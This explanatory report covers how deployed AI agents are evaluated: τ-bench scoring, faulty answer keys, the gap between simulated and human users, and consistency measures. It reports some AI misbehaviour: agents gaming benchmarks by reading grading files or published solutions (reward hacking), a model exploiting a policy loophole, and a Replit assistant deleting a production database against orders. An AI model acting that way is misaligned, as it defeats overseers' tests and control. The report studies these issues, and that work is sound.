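# Evaluating deployed AI agents: noisy environments, human trust and unknown failures

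## What is being evaluated when an AI agent is deployed?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools and acting on their results. A tool is software, such as a database search or a payment service, that the model can operate by writing a request in a fixed format. Companies use agents to answer customers, sort incident reports for software engineers and prepare requests for insurance approval. Researchers usually judge an agent by its success rate on a fixed set of test tasks, which is the share of attempts that meet a stated criterion.

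An agent at work in a company meets conditions that such a collection leaves out. The data change while it is running, customers write unclear messages, and some of its actions cost money. Employees may check its work or may stop checking. Evaluating a deployed agent means studying how well the whole system, including the people, works under these conditions and how it fails.

### One run, step by step

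In this invented example, an airline's agent changes bookings for customers in a chat window. The agent can look up a customer's bookings, search for flights, change a booking, and charge or refund a card. The airline's written policy requires the agent to state the price and wait for a yes before it changes anything. A customer writes that she has to fly home from Denver on Friday instead of Thursday and will not pay more than $100 for the change.

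1. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, gathers the policy, the descriptions of the tools and the customer's message, and sends them to the model.
2. The model writes a tool call that requests the customer's bookings. The scaffold runs the call and returns two bookings, one of which leaves Denver on Thursday.
3. The model writes another call, a search for Friday flights. A direct flight costs $140 more than the old ticket, and a flight with one stop costs $60 more.
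4. The direct flight is over the customer's limit, so the agent offers the one with a stop. The customer says yes.
5. The agent changes the booking, charges $60, reads the confirmation, tells the customer and ends the run.

In their review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) describe the same loop in general terms, with a model inferring a step, acting, observing the result and using it to shape the next step. They call this loop easy to draw but hard to validate. The model has to pick the right subgoal, fill in the tool call correctly, notice when a result is incomplete and stop for the right reason. The airline's agent could go wrong as early as the second step, by picking the other booking.

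The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, selects what the model sees, executes the model's actions and ends the run, according to *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks. The scaffold also keeps the trajectory, the full record of the agent's steps, tool calls and observations in one run. A trajectory can read well even when the agent has failed the task. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide for developers, an agent may end the conversation by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

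### How a tool-use benchmark scores an agent

A tool-use benchmark tests whether an agent calls tools correctly, using a fixed set of automatically scored tasks in a closed environment. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a well-known one, *τ-bench*, at the company Sierra. It covers airline bookings and tests whether agents can converse with a user and follow a company's rules, two things earlier benchmarks had left out.

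The airline part has 50 tasks. Its database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, all made up. For each task the software loads the database in a known state and gives the agent the written policy, along with six tools that read the database and six that change it. The agent cannot see the database except through those tools. On the other side of the conversation sits a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer. It has private instructions on who it is and what it wants, and it reveals them as the conversation goes on. When the conversation ends, a program compares the result with an answer key. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, restate the rule as two conditions, which amount to a product of two numbers that are each 0 or 1:

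score = (final database matches the key) × (replies contain the required information)

In such a test, the answer key for the invented customer would contain her reservation on the one-stop Friday flight and a charge of $60. It might also require the figure 60 to appear somewhere in the agent's replies. An agent would then score 0 if it booked the direct flight, or if it made the right change but never mentioned the price.

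This is a stricter test than reading the conversation and judging whether it went well, and it is easy to repeat. It works because each task has one correct end state, so a program can do the marking. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) explain in *τ²-Bench*, the successor to the original benchmark, that the original's user instructions were carefully worded to give each task a single solvable path.

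The rule can pass bad runs and fail good ones. Yao and colleagues note that a pass is necessary but not sufficient for a good run. If the airline's agent had changed the booking without waiting for the customer's yes, it would have broken the policy but left the same database. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-Bench because it found a loophole in the policy that gave the user a better result than the key allowed for. Some keys were also wrong. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and Sierra has since issued corrections.

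### What deployment adds

The benchmark's database doesn't change while the agent and customer talk. At a real airline, other people are buying seats during the conversation, so the $60 fare may be gone by the time the customer agrees, and nobody reloads the database afterwards. Zhu and Cai draw the important boundary between a state that testers can reset and a live one where consequences spread to other people. For example, if the agent cancels the wrong seat and another passenger buys it, the original passenger loses that seat.

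Real customers also depart from the script. Seshadri and colleagues took 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so its absolute scores are out of date, but the comparison between people and simulated users is still informative. With American participants, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had never passed with a simulated user, and 39% of the time on tasks it had passed in 60% of simulated runs. Chance probably accounts for part of both gaps, because each task had only five simulated runs. The overall averages hide most of the difference, since the agent succeeded 45% of the time with American participants and 50% with simulated users, a figure fixed by the choice of tasks. The simulated users were also more polite than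 the people and asked more questions.

Customers may also have to do some of the work. Barres and colleagues built a telephone-support test in which the user has to act, such as by switching off airplane mode when the agent asks. Agents running on early-2025 models succeeded about 20 percentage points less often when they had to guide a user through the steps than when they controlled every tool themselves.

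A deployment configuration is the set of permissions, tools, approval steps and means of undoing actions that an organisation sets up for an agent. The invented airline lets its agent make changes that cost up to $200 without asking staff. For larger changes and all refunds, the agent must send an approval prompt, which is a request for a person to allow one proposed action before the agent takes it. Staff can reverse a change for one day, provided nobody has bought the old seat.

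Permissions limit what an agent can do even when it ignores its instructions. The policy text tells the agent not to issue refunds on its own, but a model may still try. If the refund tool rejects any call without a staff member's approval, the attempt fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite a case with only an instruction in place, in which an assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a production database despite orders not to.

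People direct, check, stop or correct deployed agents at several points. This is called oversight, and there is a lot of it in current practice. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems between April and November 2025. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Three quarters of the teams used no formal benchmark. The researchers found respondents largely through their professional networks, and agents have since become much more capable, so the percentages may not apply to other teams or to current agents.

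People also oversee agents in different ways. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 50.5% of survey respondents set limits before the agent started, while 30.8% reviewed its changes step by step. One interviewee complained that close supervision turned the user of an agent into its maintainer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends requiring human decisions based on an action's risk and how easily someone can reverse it, and relaxing the requirements as the agent proves reliable. An agent following that advice might make a $60 change unattended but would need approval to send a refund to a new card.

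### Why the model alone is the wrong unit

An agent's score is commonly reported under the name of its model, but even on a benchmark the score also depends on the scaffold, the software that runs the model as an agent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own, Claude Code. According to the same paper, researchers report differences of 2 to 4 points between models as meaningful advances.

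Part of such a gap may be luck, since agents give different results when run twice. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested this by running seven models in three scaffolds, then repeating runs with nothing changed. On its hard tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did repeating a run unchanged. Averaged over the models, no scaffold was better than another, but scaffolds did differ for particular models. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one scaffold led another by 14 points over two runs.

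The evidence does not support the idea that a good scaffold improves every model. This hardly matters to a company about to deploy an agent, because it will run one model in one scaffold and needs to test that pairing. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) similarly recommends treating the scaffold as part of the system when evaluating a deployed system, and testing across several scaffolds when studying the model itself. It found that agreement between rankings of the same models in different scaffolds depended heavily on the benchmark, from 0.15 on a set of web tasks to 0.85 on a set of tasks called CORE-Bench Hard, though the lower figure is very uncertain.

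Zhu and Cai include more than software in the system being evaluated, which they define as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment, and U the user or institution that delegates authority. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, likewise treat trustworthiness as a property of the full deployed system, including its prompts, tools and guardrails. For the airline, it is practical to separate the model, the scaffold, the deployment configuration and the people, because the airline can change its permissions or its staffing overnight without changing the other parts.

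Suppose two airlines buy the same agent, and it gets 950 of every 1,000 changes right at both (these numbers are invented too). At one airline, employees check each proposed change. They catch 40 of the 50 errors but also reject 30 correct changes, so ten wrong changes reach passengers and staff redo 70 by hand. The other airline has no checks, so all 50 errors go through. Passengers report 35 of them in time for staff to reverse them, which leaves 15. A benchmark would give both airlines the same score. Which airline has the better system depends on what the checking costs and how bad the remaining errors are.

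### Three unknowns

Neither airline could have known those figures before launch. Testing can show how well the agent does on the tasks in the test, but it doesn't show how the surroundings will disturb the agent, how people will rely on it or which errors it will make.

**Evaluation covers how an agent's surroundings will disturb it.** Noise is ordinary, non-hostile disturbance, such as a vague request, a tool that returns half its results, or an interface that changed last night. Robustness is how well performance holds up when wording, tools or surroundings change but the task does not. Consistency is how similar the results are when an agent repeats the same task, and an agent can lack it even when nothing around it changes. Suppose the airline's agent succeeds on 90% of clear requests and 60% of vague ones (invented rates). If 10% of requests are vague, it will succeed 87% of the time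 overall, and if 40% are vague, 78%. The airline can measure both success rates in advance, but it learns the share of vague requests from its customers. Qi and colleagues make the general point that a benchmark draws its situations from a narrower range than deployment does, so its average may be a poor estimate of average performance in deployment.

**How people will rely on it.** Overtrust means relying on an agent when it is wrong. After approving sixty correct proposals in a morning, an employee at the airline approves the next one without reading it, and it cancels the wrong booking. Undertrust means rejecting or redoing an agent's work when it is right. A colleague who saw the agent misquote a fare last week now searches for every flight by hand, including the many that the agent priced correctly. More approval prompts do not reliably prevent overtrust. Zhu and Cai warn that people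 come to approve prompts by habit, and that asking for confirmation of everything can remove the benefit of having an agent.

The agent's stated confidence could help staff decide what to check, depending on two qualities that Rabanser and colleagues distinguish, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the agent is right. When a well-calibrated agent states 80% confidence, it succeeds about 80% of the time. Discrimination is whether the agent states higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that reports 95% confidence on every booking and is right on 95% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help staff find the other 5%.

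**Which errors it will make.** *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences and failures before deployment, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. It concludes that people have to supervise agents while they run. There are far too many action sequences to list, but it is less clear that this is true of failure modes, the recurring kinds of failure, since a long list of incidents may reduce to a much shorter list of kinds. One way to look for kinds that no test anticipated is open-world evaluation, the close study of an agent on one or a few long, real tasks, usually outside a closed test environment.

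Silent defects are the hardest errors to count, since they pass the existing checks and give no warning. The airline's agent might move a passenger to the right flight at the right price but fail to carry over her wheelchair request. The employee who approves the change sees the correct date and fare, so the omission goes unnoticed until the passenger gets to the airport.

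## Why can a good benchmark score mislead about real use?

A benchmark score records how many tasks an agent passed, but companies read it as evidence of a broader ability, such as serving airline customers. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what people take it to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which applies the standards of psychological testing to agents, divides the evidence for construct validity into parts. A test has content validity if its tasks cover the whole ability, not just the part that is easy to measure. It has criterion validity if its scores rise and fall with some outside result, ideally performance after deployment. Its scores should also correlate with scores on related tests but not with scores on unrelated ones.

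The invented airline could check criterion validity by deploying several versions of its agent for a week each. If the version with the best test score also made the fewest wrong changes, the airline would have some reason to trust the test.

A bar exam is a reasonable test of law graduates because a person who passes it usually has other skills that lawyers need, but a language model may pass without them. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day." *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for agents, this mismatch between test and job can make a score overstate or understate real ability.

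### What pushes scores too high

A model can score well on a benchmark because it has had a lot of practice on very similar tasks, and much less on the rest of the job. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and a program rewards the successes. Both this training and benchmarks need tasks with a fixed start and a checkable end, and Kapoor and colleagues note that some software platforms now serve both purposes. Trying to raise the score can even make a model worse at the job. For example, a model gets more multiple-choice medical questions right if it guesses whenever it is unsure, but a doctor needs to know when the model is unsure.

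A cruder problem is that test tasks can leak into training data, either directly or in close paraphrase, and a model may then remember an answer instead of working it out. An agent's scaffold can also leak answers. The maintainers of Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*, a public table of results, posted a notice in December 2025 that they had removed the scores of one agent whose scaffold had given the model worked examples, some of them from the test set.

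Agents also find shortcuts for themselves during a test, for instance by looking up a published solution or reading the files used for grading. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 agent records from 15 benchmarks for such behaviour. They measured its effect as

G = S(exploit) − S(intended)

where S(exploit) is the score with the shortcut and S(intended) is the score for doing the task as its designers meant. On a task scored 0 or 1, a gap of 1 means that the agent passes with the shortcut and fails without it. The paired comparisons gave gaps of 0.45 to 1.00. Those figures show how much a shortcut is worth when an agent uses one, so they can't serve as an estimate of how inflated the average benchmark score is. The frequency of shortcuts was high in places: in a set of tasks called Frontier Science, 67.0% of the records contained evidence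 of exposed answers and reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended work.

Another kind of false pass occurs when a benchmark grades only the end state. An airline's policy often requires an agent to refuse a request, such as a demand for compensation that the rules don't allow, and the correct result is then an unchanged database. *Veritas* (2026) tested the graders of τ²-bench by feeding them deliberately altered solutions. It found that an agent that does nothing receives full marks on 23 airline tasks, because the answer key contains no database change and no information the agent must give. Those tasks therefore can't distinguish an agent that explains the refund rule from one that crashes at the start of the conversation.

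Finally, benchmarks test agents in clean, closed environments. These can only approximate the vague requests and open-ended conditions of real work, though testers can deliberately add some noise.

### What pushes scores too low

An agent may fail a task for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. Kapoor and colleagues give the examples of a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out), a limit on how many requests a service accepts, and a page element that is awkward to click. In a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, nobody steps in to clear the obstacle, so the run counts as a failure. That makes the score misleadingly low for a government that wants to know what agents could do with a little help, but not for a company that plans to leave the agent alone with the same website, where the CAPTCHA is a real obstacle.

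Small budgets have a similar effect. Kapoor and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment, costing about $20,000, in which agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. A benchmark of 50 such tasks would cost about $1 million to run once. Benchmark designers therefore choose shorter tasks and set tighter limits, so the scores are weak evidence of what an agent can do with more time and money.

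Some of the failures that benchmarks record are caused by faulty grading or broken tasks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed 150 runs by agents that operate a computer through its screen, all of which benchmarks had marked as failed. The verdict was wrong in 15.3% of them, because the grader had rejected correct work or the task was broken. The WebArena benchmark, for example, failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations. The paper found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures in WorkArena, a benchmark that directly checks the records in the underlying business software.

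Checking records directly works only if the answer key is right, and answer keys are often wrong. *SALUS* (2026) reports a manual review of 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, a benchmark in which a model turns a question into a database query. The reviewers found errors in 68 of the tasks (34%). The BIRD team's November 2025 update changed 21 of those 68 tasks and left the other 47 as they were. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, includes faulty measurement as one of six main groups of problems.

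### The faulty airline tasks in τ-bench

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) checked all 50 of τ-bench's original airline tasks by hand and list 24 as faulty in *SABER*. In one task, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel it. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, yet the answer key had the agent send a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Other keys had the agent charge for bags that should have been free or put the wrong passengers on a new booking. Several accepted only one of the outcomes the policy allowed, such as a booking with no checked bags when one with three free bags was equally valid.

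The customers' instructions were also incomplete in 31 of the 50 tasks, lacking detail that the answer depended on. For example, one customer is to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, only one of which matches the answer key.

Cuadron and colleagues estimate that these faults capped scores at roughly 70%. If no agent could pass a task with a wrong key, the cap would have been 26 out of 50, or 52%. So agents can pass some of the faulty tasks, either because they happen to reach the one accepted outcome or because they make the mistake that is in the key. A wrong key can therefore raise a score as well as lower it. In the delayed-flight task, an agent earned its point by giving away $150 against the rules.

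The team repaired the tasks and ran three models on both versions, averaging over three runs. GPT-5 rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, Claude Sonnet 4 from 51.3% to 72.1%, and Qwen3-Thinking from 49.3% to 58.5%. GPT-5 moved from last place to first. The original ranking meant little, since only six points, or three tasks out of 50, separated the top and bottom models. On the repaired tasks the gap was 20 points, so the errors had obscured a sizeable difference between the models.

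Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 tasks and analyzed the other 26 as a clean set. On the public tables of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the highest success rate is 58.8% on the full set and 83.1% on the clean set. The agents' stated confidence also matched their results better on the clean set, where the best calibration score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.93, compared with 0.74 on the full set. Rabanser and colleagues explain that an agent looks overconfident when it confidently solves a task but a wrong answer key marks it as failed. Safety scores improved for nearly all agents, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. An agent that fails against the same wrong key every time looks perfectly consistent, so removing those tasks does not necessarily raise its consistency score.

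Neither method isolates the effect of the wrong keys. Leaving out the 24 tasks changes the mix, and those tasks may have been harder than the rest. Repairing them kept the mix but also made the customers' instructions clearer, which makes the test easier and perhaps less like a real conversation. Some repairs are debatable. In one task, a customer says someone has already approved a cancellation by phone. The original key had the agent look up the booking and do nothing else, while the new key has the agent cancel it. An airline worried about customers inventing such approvals might prefer the original key.

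### Simulated users compared with people

Even when a benchmark's answer keys are correct, its simulated customer can still be unrealistic. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench with people in place of the simulated user. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and used all 165 tasks (115 retail and 50 airline). Different people did each task in three separate rounds, for a total of 495 conversations. The participants chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2, ended the conversation when they thought the task was finished, and filled in a survey. A language model screened out conversations in which the participant had not played the role properly. The researchers then ran the same tasks and agent with 31 different language models as the customer. Four of these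 were specially trained to imitate users or to behave more like people.

The team compared the customers' messages on four dimensions:

- Communication style covers features such as length and politeness. With GPT-4o as the customer, 49.0% of messages contained a polite expression, against 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's.
- Information pattern is how much the customer reveals and how early. UserLM-8B, one of the models trained to imitate users, packed 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, into the average message. People gave 2.6.
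- Clarification covers questions and signs of doubt or certainty. GPT-4o sounded unsure in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate.
- Error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach. GPT-4o switched to another approach in 19.1% of messages and people in 8.4%, while people were readier to accuse the agent. The researchers counted such wording in all messages, not only in replies to a mistake, so the measure is a loose one.

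In one retail task, for example, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, the order number. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", ran into an authentication error and later could not say which order it was. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the name and ZIP code in full sentences and explained that it did not remember the order number. It then confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. The person took eight turns to finish, compared with three for the simulated user.

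To sum up such differences, Zhou and colleagues built the User-Sim Index. For each feature they took the simulator's value M and the human value H and computed a similarity, known as the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

A feature scores 100 when its two values are equal. For GPT-4o's politeness, the values are 49.0 and 15.3, so the score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Each of the four dimension scores, D1 to D4, is the average of the scores for that dimension's features.

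The index has two further components. One compares how often the agent succeeds with each kind of customer. The researchers sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty, took the difference between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people in each band, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands with more tasks. They call the result the expected calibration error, or ECE, a term borrowed from the study of stated confidence. The other component, Eval, reflects how closely the model's answers to the survey match people's. The index is the plain average of all six:

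USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

The best simulator was DeepSeek-V3.1, with 76.0. Comparing the groups of human participants with one another gave 92.7, which is a practical ceiling.

| Component | People compared with people | DeepSeek-V3.1 compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style (D1) | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information pattern (D2) | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification (D3) | 88.0 | 74.5 |
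| Error reaction (D4) | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Agent success, 100 × (1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Survey answers (Eval) | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Most of the shortfall is in style and survey answers. The gap is smallest in agent success, which matters most for a benchmark score. Other models show this difference more sharply. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 on the index, yet its ECE of 0.081 equalled the ECE found when comparing people with other people. A simulator can sound quite unlike a customer and still give roughly the right success rate. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, although OpenAI's GPT models tended to improve with capability.

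The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users put the agent in an "easy mode" because they volunteer information and go along with its mistakes. The agent succeeded less often with the four specially trained models than with people, which the researchers attribute to the models' trouble following the task instructions.

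Changing the prompt did not fix this in a small trial on 50 tasks. The team told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed too much doubt. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

### What the users thought of the result

Zhou and colleagues used the survey to compare τ-bench's automatic score with participants' judgement, and the two often disagreed. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 (fail) to be successful. They judged 33% of the conversations that scored 1 (pass) to be failures or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were nearly the same whether the agent had passed or failed.

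When users and the score disagree, either can be wrong. A customer can't see the database and may not notice that the agent booked the wrong date. A customer may also be happy with a refund that the policy forbids. But the study used the original tasks, so some of the zeros came from faulty answer keys. The airline needs both measures, because a passenger can be satisfied in the chat and then find the wrong booking at the airport.

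Language models were poor substitutes for the survey. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, and it also overestimated how much users would want to use the agent again. It rated task success slightly lower than people did.

### Which customers the simulator resembles

Zhou and colleagues studied people in one country, mostly native English speakers. Seshadri and colleagues compared groups of people in four countries, using 18 retail tasks. They recruited about 40 people for most groups and gave each person four tasks. In the United States, they compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age bands. In India, Kenya and Nigeria, all participants were aged 18 to 34.

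The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though the 33.4% figure is based on only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and could have been due to chance.

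Simulated users also predicted outcomes less well for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The study's version of the ECE was 20.3 percentage points for these speakers and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. Part of the higher error comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. The agent succeeded on them half the time with simulated users, so a group with a success rate near 40% would necessarily show an error of about ten points or more. The lower success rate among speakers of African American Vernacular English is therefore the firmer finding, and a benchmark with one simulated customer would not have revealed it.

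The choice of model to simulate the customer also changes the score. The same agent's success rate on all 115 retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A company comparing its own result with a published one could mistake such a difference for evidence that one agent is better.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and judged who had caused each failure. With simulated users, they blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of failures and the user alone for 40.0%. With people, they blamed the agent alone for 24.5% and the user alone for 62.2%. A developer who studies only simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's tool calls and could miss the misunderstandings that cause conversations with people to fail.

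The same result is a reason for caution about both human trials. The participants were acting out someone else's errand from an instruction sheet, and some will have skipped or misread a line. A real customer who has to fly home on Friday is unlikely to forget the day. This role-playing may explain some of the gap between people and simulated users, including the "easy mode" that Zhou and colleagues describe. How much it explains is unknown, and measuring it would require a trial with customers who have real bookings.

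### What benchmarks and simulators can still support

Trials with people are slow and costly. Zhou and colleagues needed 451 participants to test a single agent, and a company that updates its agent every week can't repeat that for every update. It can instead run each version on a benchmark, using the same tasks and starting data. If the score drops by more than it usually varies between runs of one version, the update is the likely cause. Standard tasks also let separate research groups compare results. Kapoor and colleagues, who advocate close study of a few real tasks, concede that such studies can't cleanly rank models.

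A benchmark is also useful for finding definite faults. If the airline's agent charges a card without permission even when a patient, polite simulated customer has stated everything clearly, the airline has found a problem worth fixing, even if that customer wasn't very lifelike.

Comparisons between agents have less evidence behind them than it may appear. Simulated users are often defended on the grounds that they raise every agent's score by a similar amount and so preserve the ranking, but neither human trial tested this, because each had people use only one agent. When Zhou and colleagues swapped in a different agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the order of five simulators stayed largely the same, but this doesn't show whether the order of agents would hold with real people. They recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people do a smaller set of easier and harder tasks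 from each domain to check the ranking.

Some conclusions require testing with real people from the start. A 75% success rate in simulation doesn't show that three quarters of real customers will get what they came for, that they will be satisfied, or that the agent serves all groups equally well.

### How the successors have responded

Sierra has revised τ-bench more than once. For τ²-bench, released in June 2025, it audited the simulated users in all domains. Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real-world scenarios* reports that some had ended conversations too early or left out constraints, and that the company corrected these errors. Cuadron and colleagues pointed out that the faulty airline answer keys remained. Sierra released corrections to those keys with τ³-bench on March 18, 2026. Barres and colleagues credit outside audits, above all one from Amazon, and contributions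 from Anthropic in their announcement.

τ³-bench also covers more of the job. In a new banking part, the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 company documents. The best model at the release, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of those tasks, and about 40% when it received exactly the documents it needed. Another addition replaces typed chat with phone calls. Voice agents succeeded on 31% to 51% of tasks with clear audio and 26% to 38% with background noise, accents and interruptions. Models have improved a good deal since March, so the scores are dated, but they show how much a clean text chat had left out.

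The end-state problem remains after the corrections. *Veritas* (November 2026) found 23 tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. Its collection includes the banking tasks, so it evidently checked a version from after the corrections. Some of the corrections create such tasks. When Cuadron and colleagues removed undeserved compensation from an answer key, the right answer became an unchanged database. A grader could require the agent to tell the customer why it is refusing, but recognising a good explanation is harder than comparing two databases.

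Sierra's newest test, *Hyper-𝜏-bench*, instead measures whether a model can build a customer-service agent using documents and what people tell it.

Other researchers have tried to make the simulated customers less agreeable. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) gives them emotions in ten domains, including airlines, banking and telehealth. A manual review of all 580 tasks found 101 that needed correction before they could be included. A person also used the agent's tools to complete selected tasks that the tested models had failed in every trial, which shows that those tasks were solvable. These checks don't show whether the upset customers behave like real ones. When Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to show frustration after errors, the share of its messages with emotional wording fell from 1.3%, the same as for people, to 0.7%.

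## Will an agent that succeeds once succeed again, and can it tell when it will fail?

A benchmark usually reports an agent's average success rate, which doesn't show whether the agent fails on the same tasks every time. Suppose two airlines each test an agent on ten kinds of booking change, repeat every test many times, and measure an average success rate of 80% (all figures for the airlines are invented). One airline has a steady agent, which always succeeds at the same eight changes and always fails at the other two, so the airline can send those two to its staff and let the agent do the rest. The other has a variable agent, which succeeds at each of the ten changes 80% of the time, so the airline can't safely leave any kind of request to it.

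Three measures help to distinguish such agents. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its runs are independent, then for that task:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Outcome consistency on a task is 1 when the agent always gets the same result and 0 when it succeeds half the time. A benchmark's outcome consistency is the average over its tasks.

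| Measure | Steady agent | Variable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Which agent is better depends on whether a failed try can be discarded. A programmer can test an agent's code, throw it away if it fails and try again. Pass@k matters most here, and the variable agent is the better choice because it will almost certainly succeed within five tries. An airline's agent, however, charges the customer's card on the first try. If five customers want the same change, the variable agent has only a 33% chance of serving all five correctly.

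An agent can score high on consistency and still perform badly, because failing every time also counts as consistent. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, succeeded in only 20.5% of its runs on τ-bench's airline tasks, yet Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports its outcome consistency as 0.761.

### Estimating consistency from a few runs

Testers don't know p and have to estimate it from a small number of runs. With K runs per task, the expected value of the estimated consistency is

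(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

The second term appears because a few runs often have the same outcome by chance. The variable agent's true consistency is 0.36, but its expected score over five runs is 0.36 + 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 5, or about 0.49. An agent that succeeds half the time has a true consistency of 0 but an expected score of 0.20 over five runs. With 20 runs per task, the variable agent's expected score falls to 0.39.

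Rabanser and colleagues, who used this measure in their Princeton University study of agent reliability, first made an error in the other direction. The formula in their preprint gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so four successes out of five scored as badly as three out of five. Four readers spotted the mistake, and the final paper uses (2p − 1)². On the study's results website, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers explain that they want to describe the runs they observed, not estimate what further runs would show. That is fair when comparing agents with the same number of runs. But a company deploying an agent cares about further runs, so it should correct the score by multiplying the shortfall from 1 by K/(K − 1). The variable agent's shortfall is 0.51, and 0.51 × 5/4 is 0.64, which brings the score back to 0.36.

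### Confidence that helps staff decide what to check

An agent that fails unpredictably would be easier to use if users could tell from its stated confidence when it was likely to fail. Rabanser and colleagues score calibration and discrimination from 0 to 1.

The calibration score is based on the gap between average stated confidence and success rate, measured separately in bands of runs with similar confidence. The score is 1 minus the average gap, with more weight given to bands with more runs. The discrimination score, widely known as AUROC, compares every success with every failure and is the share of these pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Ties count as half, so an agent whose confidence carries no information scores 0.5.

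The Brier score reflects both qualities:

Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

where c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. (Statisticians usually leave out the subtraction from 1, so that lower is better.) An agent gets its best expected score by stating its true probability of success.

Suppose the airline's agent makes 100 changes and gets 80 right, and staff have time to check the 20 with the lowest confidence. The agent could state its confidence in many ways, including these four:

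| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Errors found in 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
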